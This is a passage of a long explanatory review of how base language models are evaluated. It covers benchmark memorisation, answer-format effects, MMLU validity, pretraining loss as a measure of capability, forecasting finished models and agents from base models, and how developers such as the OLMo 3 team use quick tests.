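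Memorised text is by far the most likely explanation for this pattern. Mathematical skill alone can't explain it, because a model that could predict the wording of problems from general knowledge should also have completed some from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which were published after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench.

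The test can't measure how much memorisation raised the models' ordinary scores, since a model may have been able to solve some of the problems it had memorised. It can also miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised an answer but not the exact wording of the question. The models could write out whole solutions, so the results don't show how often they could recall an answer immediately. In principle, memorisation could distort direct-answer tests even more, because a model that recalls an answer doesn't need the intermediate steps that the format rules out.

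Wu and colleagues also used memorisation to explain why other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on standard maths tests even when the rewards were random. They reproduced this result on MATH-500, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the model to retrieve solutions it already remembered.

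This matters to the dispute about repeated sampling because Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models, which memorised solutions may have helped on some of the older tests. The result on Minerva is less doubtful because the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models completed almost none of its problems. The 32-billion-parameter model may have memorised more.

New questions, written by people or generated by a program, are the most reliable remedy. A program can keep producing new questions, but they may test a narrower skill. For example, long sums with random numbers can't replace MATH-500, which also requires a model to work out what to calculate.

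### Practice with the test's format

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any of the test questions. Developers increasingly include exam-style questions in pretraining data, or choose the data by checking which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It makes comparisons between models misleading, although they don't consider it cheating.

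They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Newer models often use more computation, so the comparison had to allow for this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the following formula to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

*C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same amount of computation. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

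Next, they trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

| Test | Difference between newer and older models | Difference after the same practice |
|---|---|---|
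| MMLU, letters | 7 points | Under 1 point |
| GSM8K | 19 points | Under 1 point |
| ARC-Challenge, letters | 12 points | Under 2 points |
| HellaSwag, letters | 11 points | Under 1 point |
| MMLU, cloze | Under 1 point | – |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | Under 1 point | – |
| HellaSwag, cloze | Under 2 points | – |

The comparison between letters and cloze is the strongest evidence. On all three tests, the newer models had a large advantage with letters and almost none with cloze, though the questions were the same. More knowledge or memorised answers should have raised their scores in both formats. It is more likely that they had become better at answering with letters, a skill GPT-3 largely lacked.

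The evidence from GSM8K is weaker because it has no equivalent of the cloze comparison. Training on 600,000 maths examples presumably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores afterwards could mean that the newer models had already learned this mathematics during pretraining, in which case they really were more able before the extra training.

The adjustment can also change which models look best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 models did better than Llama 2 models for the same amount of computation, and Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend. So a Pythia model that scored 25% on MMLU had knowledge that it could use only after some practice.

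Practice also made ability visible in smaller models. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² pretraining operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, 23 times fewer. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in large models partly because of the test's format.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a related effect within a single pretraining run. Facts typically became retrievable through sentence completion after 70,000 training steps and through multiple-choice questions after 99,000. They took far longer to become retrievable when the model had to verify a statement.

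Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This takes little computation compared with pretraining, but it requires access to the weights and a suitable set of practice questions. The score then measures how well a model does after practice, which may be more useful because developers nearly always train base models further before releasing them. For knowledge tests, cloze scoring avoids much of the problem without extra training.

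### Whether a base model is trying to answer

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to testing base models' reasoning at all. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, which is not always correct. A textbook, for instance, may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. If a base model continues a question with "C", it might have gone on to explain why C is wrong. Software that scores only the letter would record a failure of reasoning, although the model was only producing a likely continuation.

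Their experiment shows how a base model could appear to reason logically when it is only copying. One prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. A model can produce this by choosing the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it. In a second version, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner." The same rule now gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, because Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch.

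Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters on 7,600 prompts where copying produces a valid answer and 7,600 where it produces an invalid one. Most of the models usually gave the answer that copying would produce on both kinds. These models would have scored well on logic if the test had contained only the first kind. This is a good reason to include questions on which a shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

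The experiment is less convincing as an argument against all reasoning tests of base models. The prompts contained no solved examples and no statement that "nothing follows" was an acceptable answer. Chan and colleagues also didn't run the prompts on post-trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to follow instructions would fix the problem. People make the same logical mistake, and a model might have learned it from them.

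A score can be informative even if the model isn't trying to be right, just as a barometer's readings help to predict rain. Llama3-70B's letter score on ARC-Challenge was so far above chance that the model must have had some information about the correct answers. Clues in the options or memorised questions could explain part of the score, but this conclusion doesn't depend on whether the model intended to answer correctly.

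Solved examples also weaken the objection, because after five questions with correct answers, the most natural way to continue a sixth question is with another correct answer. Chan and colleagues accept that examples could help in theory, but warn that a model may copy only their format or how often each letter appears. Such copying would produce scores close to chance on a balanced test, so it can't explain high scores. Yue and colleagues provide further evidence, having found valid reasoning in many of the base-model solutions they checked by hand. That much valid reasoning would be very unlikely if correctness had no effect on what the model wrote.

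The objection is much stronger when a base model does badly. A low score might mean that the model lacked the ability, had trouble with the format or was continuing a different kind of text. Pythia's improvement after practice shows how misleading a low score can be. Patterns in a model's mistakes can mislead in the same way. If a base model commits a certain fallacy, researchers can't assume that it would do so when trying to answer correctly, or that a post-trained version would.

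Giving base models the same practice questions would help here too, because it makes a correct answer the expected continuation. Chan and colleagues don't reject such methods, but they ask researchers to show that a model was following the instructions before drawing conclusions about its reasoning. Modern pretraining data often includes questions with instructions and correct answers, so newer base models may already be easier to test in this respect. But the data also contains deliberate examples of mistakes, which developers try to exclude from post-training.

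### Checking MMLU against the criteria

*Measuring what Matters* recommends that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The review applies these recommendations to GSM8K and judges it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but not of logical reasoning in general. MMLU, in its usual form for base models with five solved examples and letter answers, follows the recommendations less closely.

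It is unclear which ability the MMLU test is meant to measure. MMLU stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, but researchers mostly use it to test knowledge. A model can often recall the answers in some of its 57 subjects, such as history, but may have to calculate them in others, such as mathematics. A ban on written reasoning affects the two kinds of subject differently, so a low overall score could mean that the model lacks knowledge or that it could not do enough steps of calculation without writing. Following the review's advice to measure components separately, a tester should report a score for each kind.

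The score also depends on a skill that the format requires. The review recommends testing such skills separately. This could be done with questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as the one about the colour of corn. Running MMLU in cloze format as well would provide a second check.

Many of the questions come from human exams, such as those for graduate-school admission and medical licensing. Examiners choose questions that distinguish between people, and these may not represent everything a model needs to know about a subject. The review gives the example of an exam without calculators, where examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would be a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers. Exam questions are also more likely to have appeared in the training data, and MMLU itself has been public for years. Testing models on unpublished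 questions of the same kind would show how much this exposure affects their scores.

MMLU gives more precise scores because it has 15,908 questions. At a score of 70%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points if the questions are independent. This precision doesn't make up for faulty questions, which reviewers have found in many subjects. If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model loses the point every time it answers that question correctly.

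The last recommendation, to justify validity, is the hardest to meet. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two conditions for scores. Different tests of the same ability should largely agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The letter and cloze versions of MMLU contain the same questions, so they should agree very closely if both measure knowledge. But among models with the same amount of pretraining computation, newer ones scored 7 points higher than older ones on the letter version and almost the same on the cloze version. A letter-version score is therefore reasonable evidence that a base model can answer exam questions in that format, but a higher score does not by itself show that one model knows more than another.

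## Whether base-model scores predict finished models and agents

Few people use a base model as it is, so developers test base models mainly to decide which one to develop further. They need to know whether a higher score predicts a better finished model. Increasingly, they also want to know which base model will make the best agent, which is harder to predict from short questions.

### From pretraining loss to accuracy

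Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the easiest result to forecast. As developers use more computation, and increase the size of the model and the amount of text to match, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + A ÷ C^α

Here *C* is the amount of computation, and *A* and *α* are constants that developers estimate from small training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. If *α* were 0.05, ten times the computation would reduce the loss above *E* by about 11%.

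Forecasting accuracy on a benchmark takes two steps. The first predicts how much probability the model will give to the correct answers, and the second predicts how many questions it will get right. The first step is fairly reliable because the correct answer is text, so its log-likelihood is the same kind of quantity as the loss. The second is harder because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

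In the invented question about blood, raising the log-likelihood of "hemoglobin" to −5.0 left "water" ahead at −4.5, so the answer was still wrong. But if a larger model has also learned that water isn't a protein, and "water" falls to −5.5, it will get the question right. So even a developer who could perfectly forecast the log-likelihood of the correct answer couldn't predict from that alone whether the model would choose it. Training can also make wrong options more likely. For example, a model that has learned to associate oxygen with blood may give more probability to both "hemoglobin" and "red blood cells".

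Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this. If the correct answer leads the best wrong one by 0.5 on every question, the model scores 100%. If it leads by 3 on half of the questions and trails by 2 on the rest, the average lead is still 0.5, but the model scores 50%.

In practice, a developer can fit an S-shaped curve to the results of smaller models and read the larger model's accuracy from it. On the steep part of such a curve, a small error in the first step becomes a large one in the second. For example, take this curve for a test with four options:

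accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × sigmoid(10 × (1 − answer loss))

An answer loss of 1.00 gives an accuracy of 62.5%, a loss of 0.95 gives 72%, and a loss of 1.05 gives 53%. A 5% error in the predicted loss therefore changes the predicted accuracy by about 9 points. Predicting accuracy directly from computation avoids combining two errors, but it still requires small models that score above chance.

The curve can also change shape. OLMo-7B's letter scores stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens before the model learned to answer with letters, so a curve fitted to its early letter scores would have predicted no progress. Bits per byte, which did well on decision accuracy, avoids this problem only because it leaves out the second step.

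### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Even an accurate forecast of a base model's score has limited use if post-training changes how models rank. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models from Meta's Llama family with their instruction-tuned versions on five sets of maths problems and one set of logic problems. At first, both versions of each model got the same kind of prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer.

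The base models did very badly. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school math problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 17.7%, while the 8B version scored 20.6%. A developer who trusted those scores would have chosen the smaller model. The likely cause was the prompt, which relied on the base models following an instruction.

Luan and colleagues replaced the instruction with a few solved problems, each laid out as "Problem", "Solution" and a final answer. They also stopped the model as soon as it began a new problem. With this prompt, the larger model scored 76.1% on CMath and the smaller one 53.4%. The agreement between the rankings of the base and instruction-tuned models also improved:

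| Models compared | Kendall's tau, instruction only | Kendall's tau, solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Six Llama models | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 16 checkpoints from Luan and colleagues' own training | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The improved test's tau of 0.78 comes from only six models, which form 15 pairs, so reversing a single pair would change tau by 0.13. Parameter counts might have predicted the order of the finished models about as well. One model has 1 billion parameters, one has 3 billion, two have 8 billion and two have 70 billion. If larger instruction-tuned models always do better, ranking the base models by size would put at least 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, for a tau of 0.73 or more.

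The 16 checkpoints are closer to a developer's real choice. They came from models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, and each received the same further training. Agreement improved on five of the six tests, but on the sixth, a Chinese version of MGSM, tau fell from 0.05 to −0.15. Even so, the average tau was 0.26, so base-model scores correctly predicted the order of only about 63% of pairs.

All these tests let the models write out their reasoning, so they don't show whether direct-answer scores predict how well finished models perform. For multiple-choice tests, Luan and colleagues recommend cloze scoring, but they checked only whether it made scores rise more steadily during training, which it usually did. On MMLU-Pro, for example, cloze scoring raised the rank correlation between a 1-billion-parameter model's score and the amount of training from 0.38 to 0.78.

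The original mismatch may be smaller in newer models. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 58.5% with the instruction alone and 60.5% with solved problems, whereas Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 6.5% to 49.2%. Qwen had apparently learned to follow such instructions before any post-training.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A developer can avoid prompts and answer formats by measuring how well a base model predicts ordinary text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using this measure to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques make use of intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large amount of text.

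Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the software looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate".

Pachocki also published OpenAI's results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 onwards, has used its own private code as the test text. Private code is useful because the models can't have memorised it from the internet. A page of notes on *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff calling the code their best held-out test and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

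overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column is a conversion of the loss into the model's average probability for the correct next token, using the geometric mean.

| Point in OpenAI's record | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
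| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The change from 40% to 47% looks small next to the change in what the models could do. Nothing in the loss itself indicates that a model should start solving open problems at 0.76, so researchers could make that connection only afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

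### How log-perplexity differs from a direct-answer test

A direct-answer test and log-perplexity can use the same forward pass, but the test scores only the answer, while log-perplexity averages over every token in a text. Most tokens in a program are brackets, spaces, repeated names and others that have little to do with solving a hard problem.

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one token that depends on solving such a problem. A better model raises the probability of that token from 2% to 50% and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Its log-perplexity falls by only 0.003, even though its direct answer to the same problem could change from wrong to right. Conversely, a model that predicts the layout of the code slightly better throughout will have a lower log-perplexity without solving anything new.

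Log-perplexity has important advantages for measuring progress. There are no wrong options to give clues, a model can't gain points by guessing, and it doesn't need to be able to answer with letters. Log-perplexity also improves gradually, so a developer can compare models that would all score zero on a difficult test. But it measures how well a model predicts a particular kind of text, and the tester still needs separate evidence that this is related to the ability of interest.

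Comparing loss per token across models also needs care, because the amount of text in a token depends on the vocabulary, and OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new vocabulary splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions concerns that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this and that the held-out text is small. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would remove the effect of the vocabulary.

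The loss might also fall faster than the models' general ability improves, because the test text is code and developers have trained recent models on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found some evidence against this for models with public weights. Log-perplexities on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, correlated strongly with one another. This does not rule out a problem with OpenAI's own small test set.

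### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the results, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It describes a fit of two connected straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

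The acceleration is striking because each reduction in loss normally takes more computation than the last. However, OpenAI's record has only 13 models, and METR excluded an unreleased one from the fit. The later slope therefore depends on the few models released since the acceleration began.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum contributor gw (2026) objected that the report should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it completed a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and used computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough for another large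 training run. gw treats this as the default explanation that others must improve on, but doesn't claim it is established.

The published figures fit this account reasonably well. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three years on METR's early trend line. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, differed little from GPT-4. So the period before 2026 looks more like one quick improvement followed by a long plateau than like slow, steady progress, though the much larger GPT-4.5 is an exception. A rapid recovery after a plateau could produce the same bend as a lasting acceleration.

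If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used the delayed improvements, but if AI is speeding up pretraining research, the rapid fall could continue. Both explanations could be true. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

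Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it to limit how capable developers may make their models, because pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

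Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index. The comparison comes from Kaplan's post, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives more of the figures.

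| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. The research group Epoch AI has a similar index, on which o1 scores about 143 and o3 about 147. The best models have improved by 14 points a year on that index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a point means about the same on both indexes, o3 was ahead of GPT-4o by roughly a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, even though their pretraining loss was almost the same.

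The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of writing more, because o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o normally doesn't. Testing both models with reasoning off would help, but it might put o3 at a disadvantage if its training had mostly taught it to reason first.

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower capability score than either reasoning model, so ranking them by loss would wrongly put it above o3. Of the two models that were not trained to reason at length, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and, as expected, scores 10 points higher. Loss may therefore be a reasonable guide to capability among models with similar post-training but a poor one when post-training differs.

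In another example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the losses, because Anthropic measures loss on its own code.

### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve through changes other than lower loss. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights and 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks, with a formula of this kind:

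capability score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

The value of *c* is the yearly rise in scores among models whose base models have the same log-perplexity. It was 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52% of the overall rate.

This suggests that base models still matter a great deal, but that a forecast based only on pretraining would miss about half the yearly improvement. Using both loss and release date, the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models it was fitted to (R² of 0.90). That figure doesn't measure how accurately loss alone would predict a new model's score.

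The release date also stands for many changes, since later models may have had more reinforcement learning or better training examples and may write longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if developers stopped improving pretraining and put more effort into everything else. The result could change more when Ivanov used only one company's models, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

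### How developers could change the loss without changing ability

The relationship between loss and ability could also weaken if developers had a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity is infinite on any text that includes one. It could still be extremely capable, since it can nearly always use another word.

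*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the same letter to make the point. A developer trying to stay above an agreed limit would presumably find a less obvious method. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that the mix of training data and the format of the test can change the result, and that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

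These objections apply mainly to using loss as a limit. A developer using loss privately to choose between base models has no reason to deceive itself, but an unusual choice of data or test format could still mislead it.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki had already acknowledged:

- Results are hard to compare across companies.
- Loss is far removed from tests that would tell a developer what to do.
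- Loss does not include improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

The unknown minimum matters for forecasting because the same reduction in loss could be a large or small share of the improvement still possible. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.65, a model at 0.76 could improve by only 0.11, but if it were 0.40, the model could improve by 0.36.

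### What an agent adds to its base model

An agent's performance depends on more than the knowledge and prediction skill of its base model. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

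A model that does well on direct answers won't necessarily lead on freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra stood out in both Nanda's and Subramani's tests without written reasoning, yet it successfully completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2. Three models can't establish a general pattern, and these scores may also depend on effort settings and the software around each model.

In a hypothetical project, a client wants an interactive chart of three years of sales. A direct-answer test might include a question about which command draws a bar chart. An agent doing the project has to open the files, notice that one uses a different date format, write the program, run it, look at the chart and fix the overlapping labels.

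Tools change which abilities an agent needs. An agent that can run a program doesn't have to do arithmetic in its forward pass, and one that can read the manual doesn't have to remember every command. A model that does poorly at arithmetic when answering directly may therefore do almost as well on this project. It still has to recognise when a tool would help, which was DeepSeek-V3's main difficulty on GSM-Agent.

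Feedback gives the agent information that neither its weights nor the original instructions contained. If a program stops because it can't read a date, the agent can use the error message to find the problem. A direct-answer test ends after the model's first answer, so it can't show whether the model would have used such a message to fix its mistake.

Recovering from errors makes a large difference over many steps. Suppose a project has 50 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any mistake it doesn't correct ruins the result. If mistakes are independent and the model corrects none of them, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

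| Share of mistakes the agent corrects | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

All three agents would score 98% on a test that asked about each step separately. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, but the example shows how two models with nearly identical direct answers could differ greatly in how often they succeed as agents.

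The scaffolding, or harness, determines what information the agent receives, which tools it can use, how much it retains and when it has to stop. In Lambert's ARC-AGI-3 example, the harness accounted for nearly all of the difference in scores. An agentic score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and a developer can raise the score without changing the model.

Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. This is a useful approximation, but Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training can do more than improve access.

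The choice of test also affects whether recent progress is visible. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived on three of its four capability measures, but not on the fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. A direct-answer test is even more restricted, so it could miss the same kind of improvement.

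### Turning agent tasks into questions for base models

A base model can't normally complete a freelance project, so *APTBench* (2025) tries to measure its potential as an agent with multiple-choice and text-completion questions. It makes these questions from real agent tasks and records of agents completing them. The questions test skills such as planning and choosing an action, in software engineering and in research that involves searching for information.

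For the sales chart, such a question might describe the files and the first three actions, then ask whether the best next action is to check the date formats, redraw the chart or send it to the client. Asking such questions takes far less compute than post-training a model and running it on the whole project. *APTBench* reports that its questions predict a model's later performance as an agent better than general-purpose benchmarks do.

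This is plausible, since planning the next step in a software repair is closer to an agent's work than answering a history question. But a question taken from a successful record starts from a situation that a competent agent has already reached, while a real agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices, including bad ones. A base model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to recover after departing from the recorded steps.

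The answer key can be a problem too, because several next actions may work equally well and the recorded one is not necessarily the best. Developers have also begun to add agent records to pretraining data, which could give newer models practice with the format, as exam-style questions did for MMLU. A tester would need to separate this advantage from better planning, perhaps by giving all the models the same practice before testing them.

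### What a correlation across a few models can show

Most evidence that base-model scores predict the scores of finished models or agents is correlational. If a test of six models found a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.98 by the usual approximation, so the true relationship could be very strong or practically absent. With 19 models, the interval would run from 0.54 to 0.92.

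Even these ranges are too narrow if the models are not independent. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so six of them may provide less evidence than six unrelated models.

The choice of models affects the correlation just as much. If a study includes models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, almost any two tests will correlate, because the larger models do better on both. A spread of release dates has the same effect, since newer models tend to have lower loss and better post-training. A developer choosing between two base models of the same size and age can't rely on a correlation that comes mainly from differences in size and age.

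The choice of models can also hide a real relationship. Among the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, the correlation between loss and capability is 0.08, practically zero. It would be negative if lower loss went with higher capability. But Kaplan used these models to illustrate what loss doesn't measure, so they are not a representative sample. Over OpenAI's history, models with much lower loss have been much more capable.

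A stronger test would record a prediction for each of many base models of similar size, give them all the same post-training and harness, and check whether the base-model scores predicted the results any better than size and computation alone. Luan and colleagues' study of 16 checkpoints is a small version of this test, without agents. The ranking of the base models agreed only weakly with the ranking of the finished ones.

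## How developers and evaluators use quick tests

Base-model scores are an imperfect guide to finished models, but developers rely on them because they don't have the resources to finish every candidate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose weights, data and code are all public. Building the base models took more than 90% of the computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter version, this took about 47 days, and post-training took another nine.

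### Choosing the training text

The OLMo 3 team had to decide how much of its training text should come from each source, such as science papers, computer code and web pages sorted into 24 topics. It trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of sources. Its rule of thumb was five models per source, so the 24 web topics alone would need about 120. For each test, the team then fitted a formula to predict a model's result from its mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average across the tests. When a source changed, the team kept the proportions of the existing mix fixed and treated it as a single source, so it had fewer new models to train.

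Models this small score near chance on many tests, so the team measured bits per byte on the correct answers. The final model was about a thousand times larger than the ones used to choose its mix. Heineman and colleagues studied a much smaller jump, from 150 million parameters to a billion, so their high decision accuracies may not carry over.

The team averaged its results over groups of similar tests. It collected 23,000 scores from 70 models, grouped tests that ranked the models in a similar order, and then moved a few tests by hand. It dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because models kept switching between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the rarer one.

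A developer who makes hundreds of decisions using the same tests will gradually fit the model to them. The OLMo 3 team therefore set aside four tests and didn't run them on the model until development was over. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, had urged all developers to do this and to declare which tests guided their decisions.

OLMo 3 compared less well with Qwen 2.5 on LBPP, a reserved programming test, than on HumanEval, which the team had used during development. On HumanEval, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scored 65.8% and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 65.6%. On LBPP, OLMo 3 scored 21.8% and Qwen scored 40.3%. Overfitting is only one possible reason for the larger gap, since LBPP is harder and OLMo 3 was already behind Qwen on the average of the programming tests used in development.

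### Watching a run and picking a checkpoint

Developers usually notice a broken training run from its loss, which they can see at every step without asking the model anything. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to automate this. Its models contain many subnetworks, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Training sometimes became unstable and the loss jumped, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek's software now detects a jump, rewinds training a short way, and has the router use slightly older weights until training settles.

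Question-based tests are more useful for finding out what each stage of training has added. *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss family of open models, describes different benchmarks for each phase, chosen to suit what the model should have learned by then. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the next version, compares the old and new base models on the same tests to check what further pretraining had added to the models' abilities with text while they were also learning to handle other kinds of input.

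Checkpoints from late in training can be hard to compare with other developers' models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports scores after each stage of mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully selected text. Its mid-training text already included conversations, instructions and records of agents at work, so its checkpoints had an advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against fully post-trained ones.

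Developers sometimes use quick tests to choose which checkpoint to release. In Project Greenhouse, Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest CORE score, an average of rescaled accuracy over 22 tasks. That checkpoint, saved after 283 billion training tokens, scored 0.004 higher than the final one, saved after 287 billion. A difference that small may be noise, but the choice mattered little because the two checkpoints were nearly the same model.

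Developers can also run a base model as an agent. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave base models a record of another model's first few steps on a task and let them continue it. Software ran each command and added the result to the text. If a model repeated itself or tried to submit before changing any files, the software gave it one hint.

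They used this on nine checkpoints of their own base model. The model fixed 10% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified at the end of its second training stage, 27% at the end of its third, and 31% at the end of its fifth. The third stage was the first to include records of agents, but it also introduced training on longer texts, so the records may not explain the whole gain in that stage. This kind of test can reveal changes that barely show up in a developer's usual questions, but it takes far more computation than reading the probability of a letter.

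### Which tests allow reasoning

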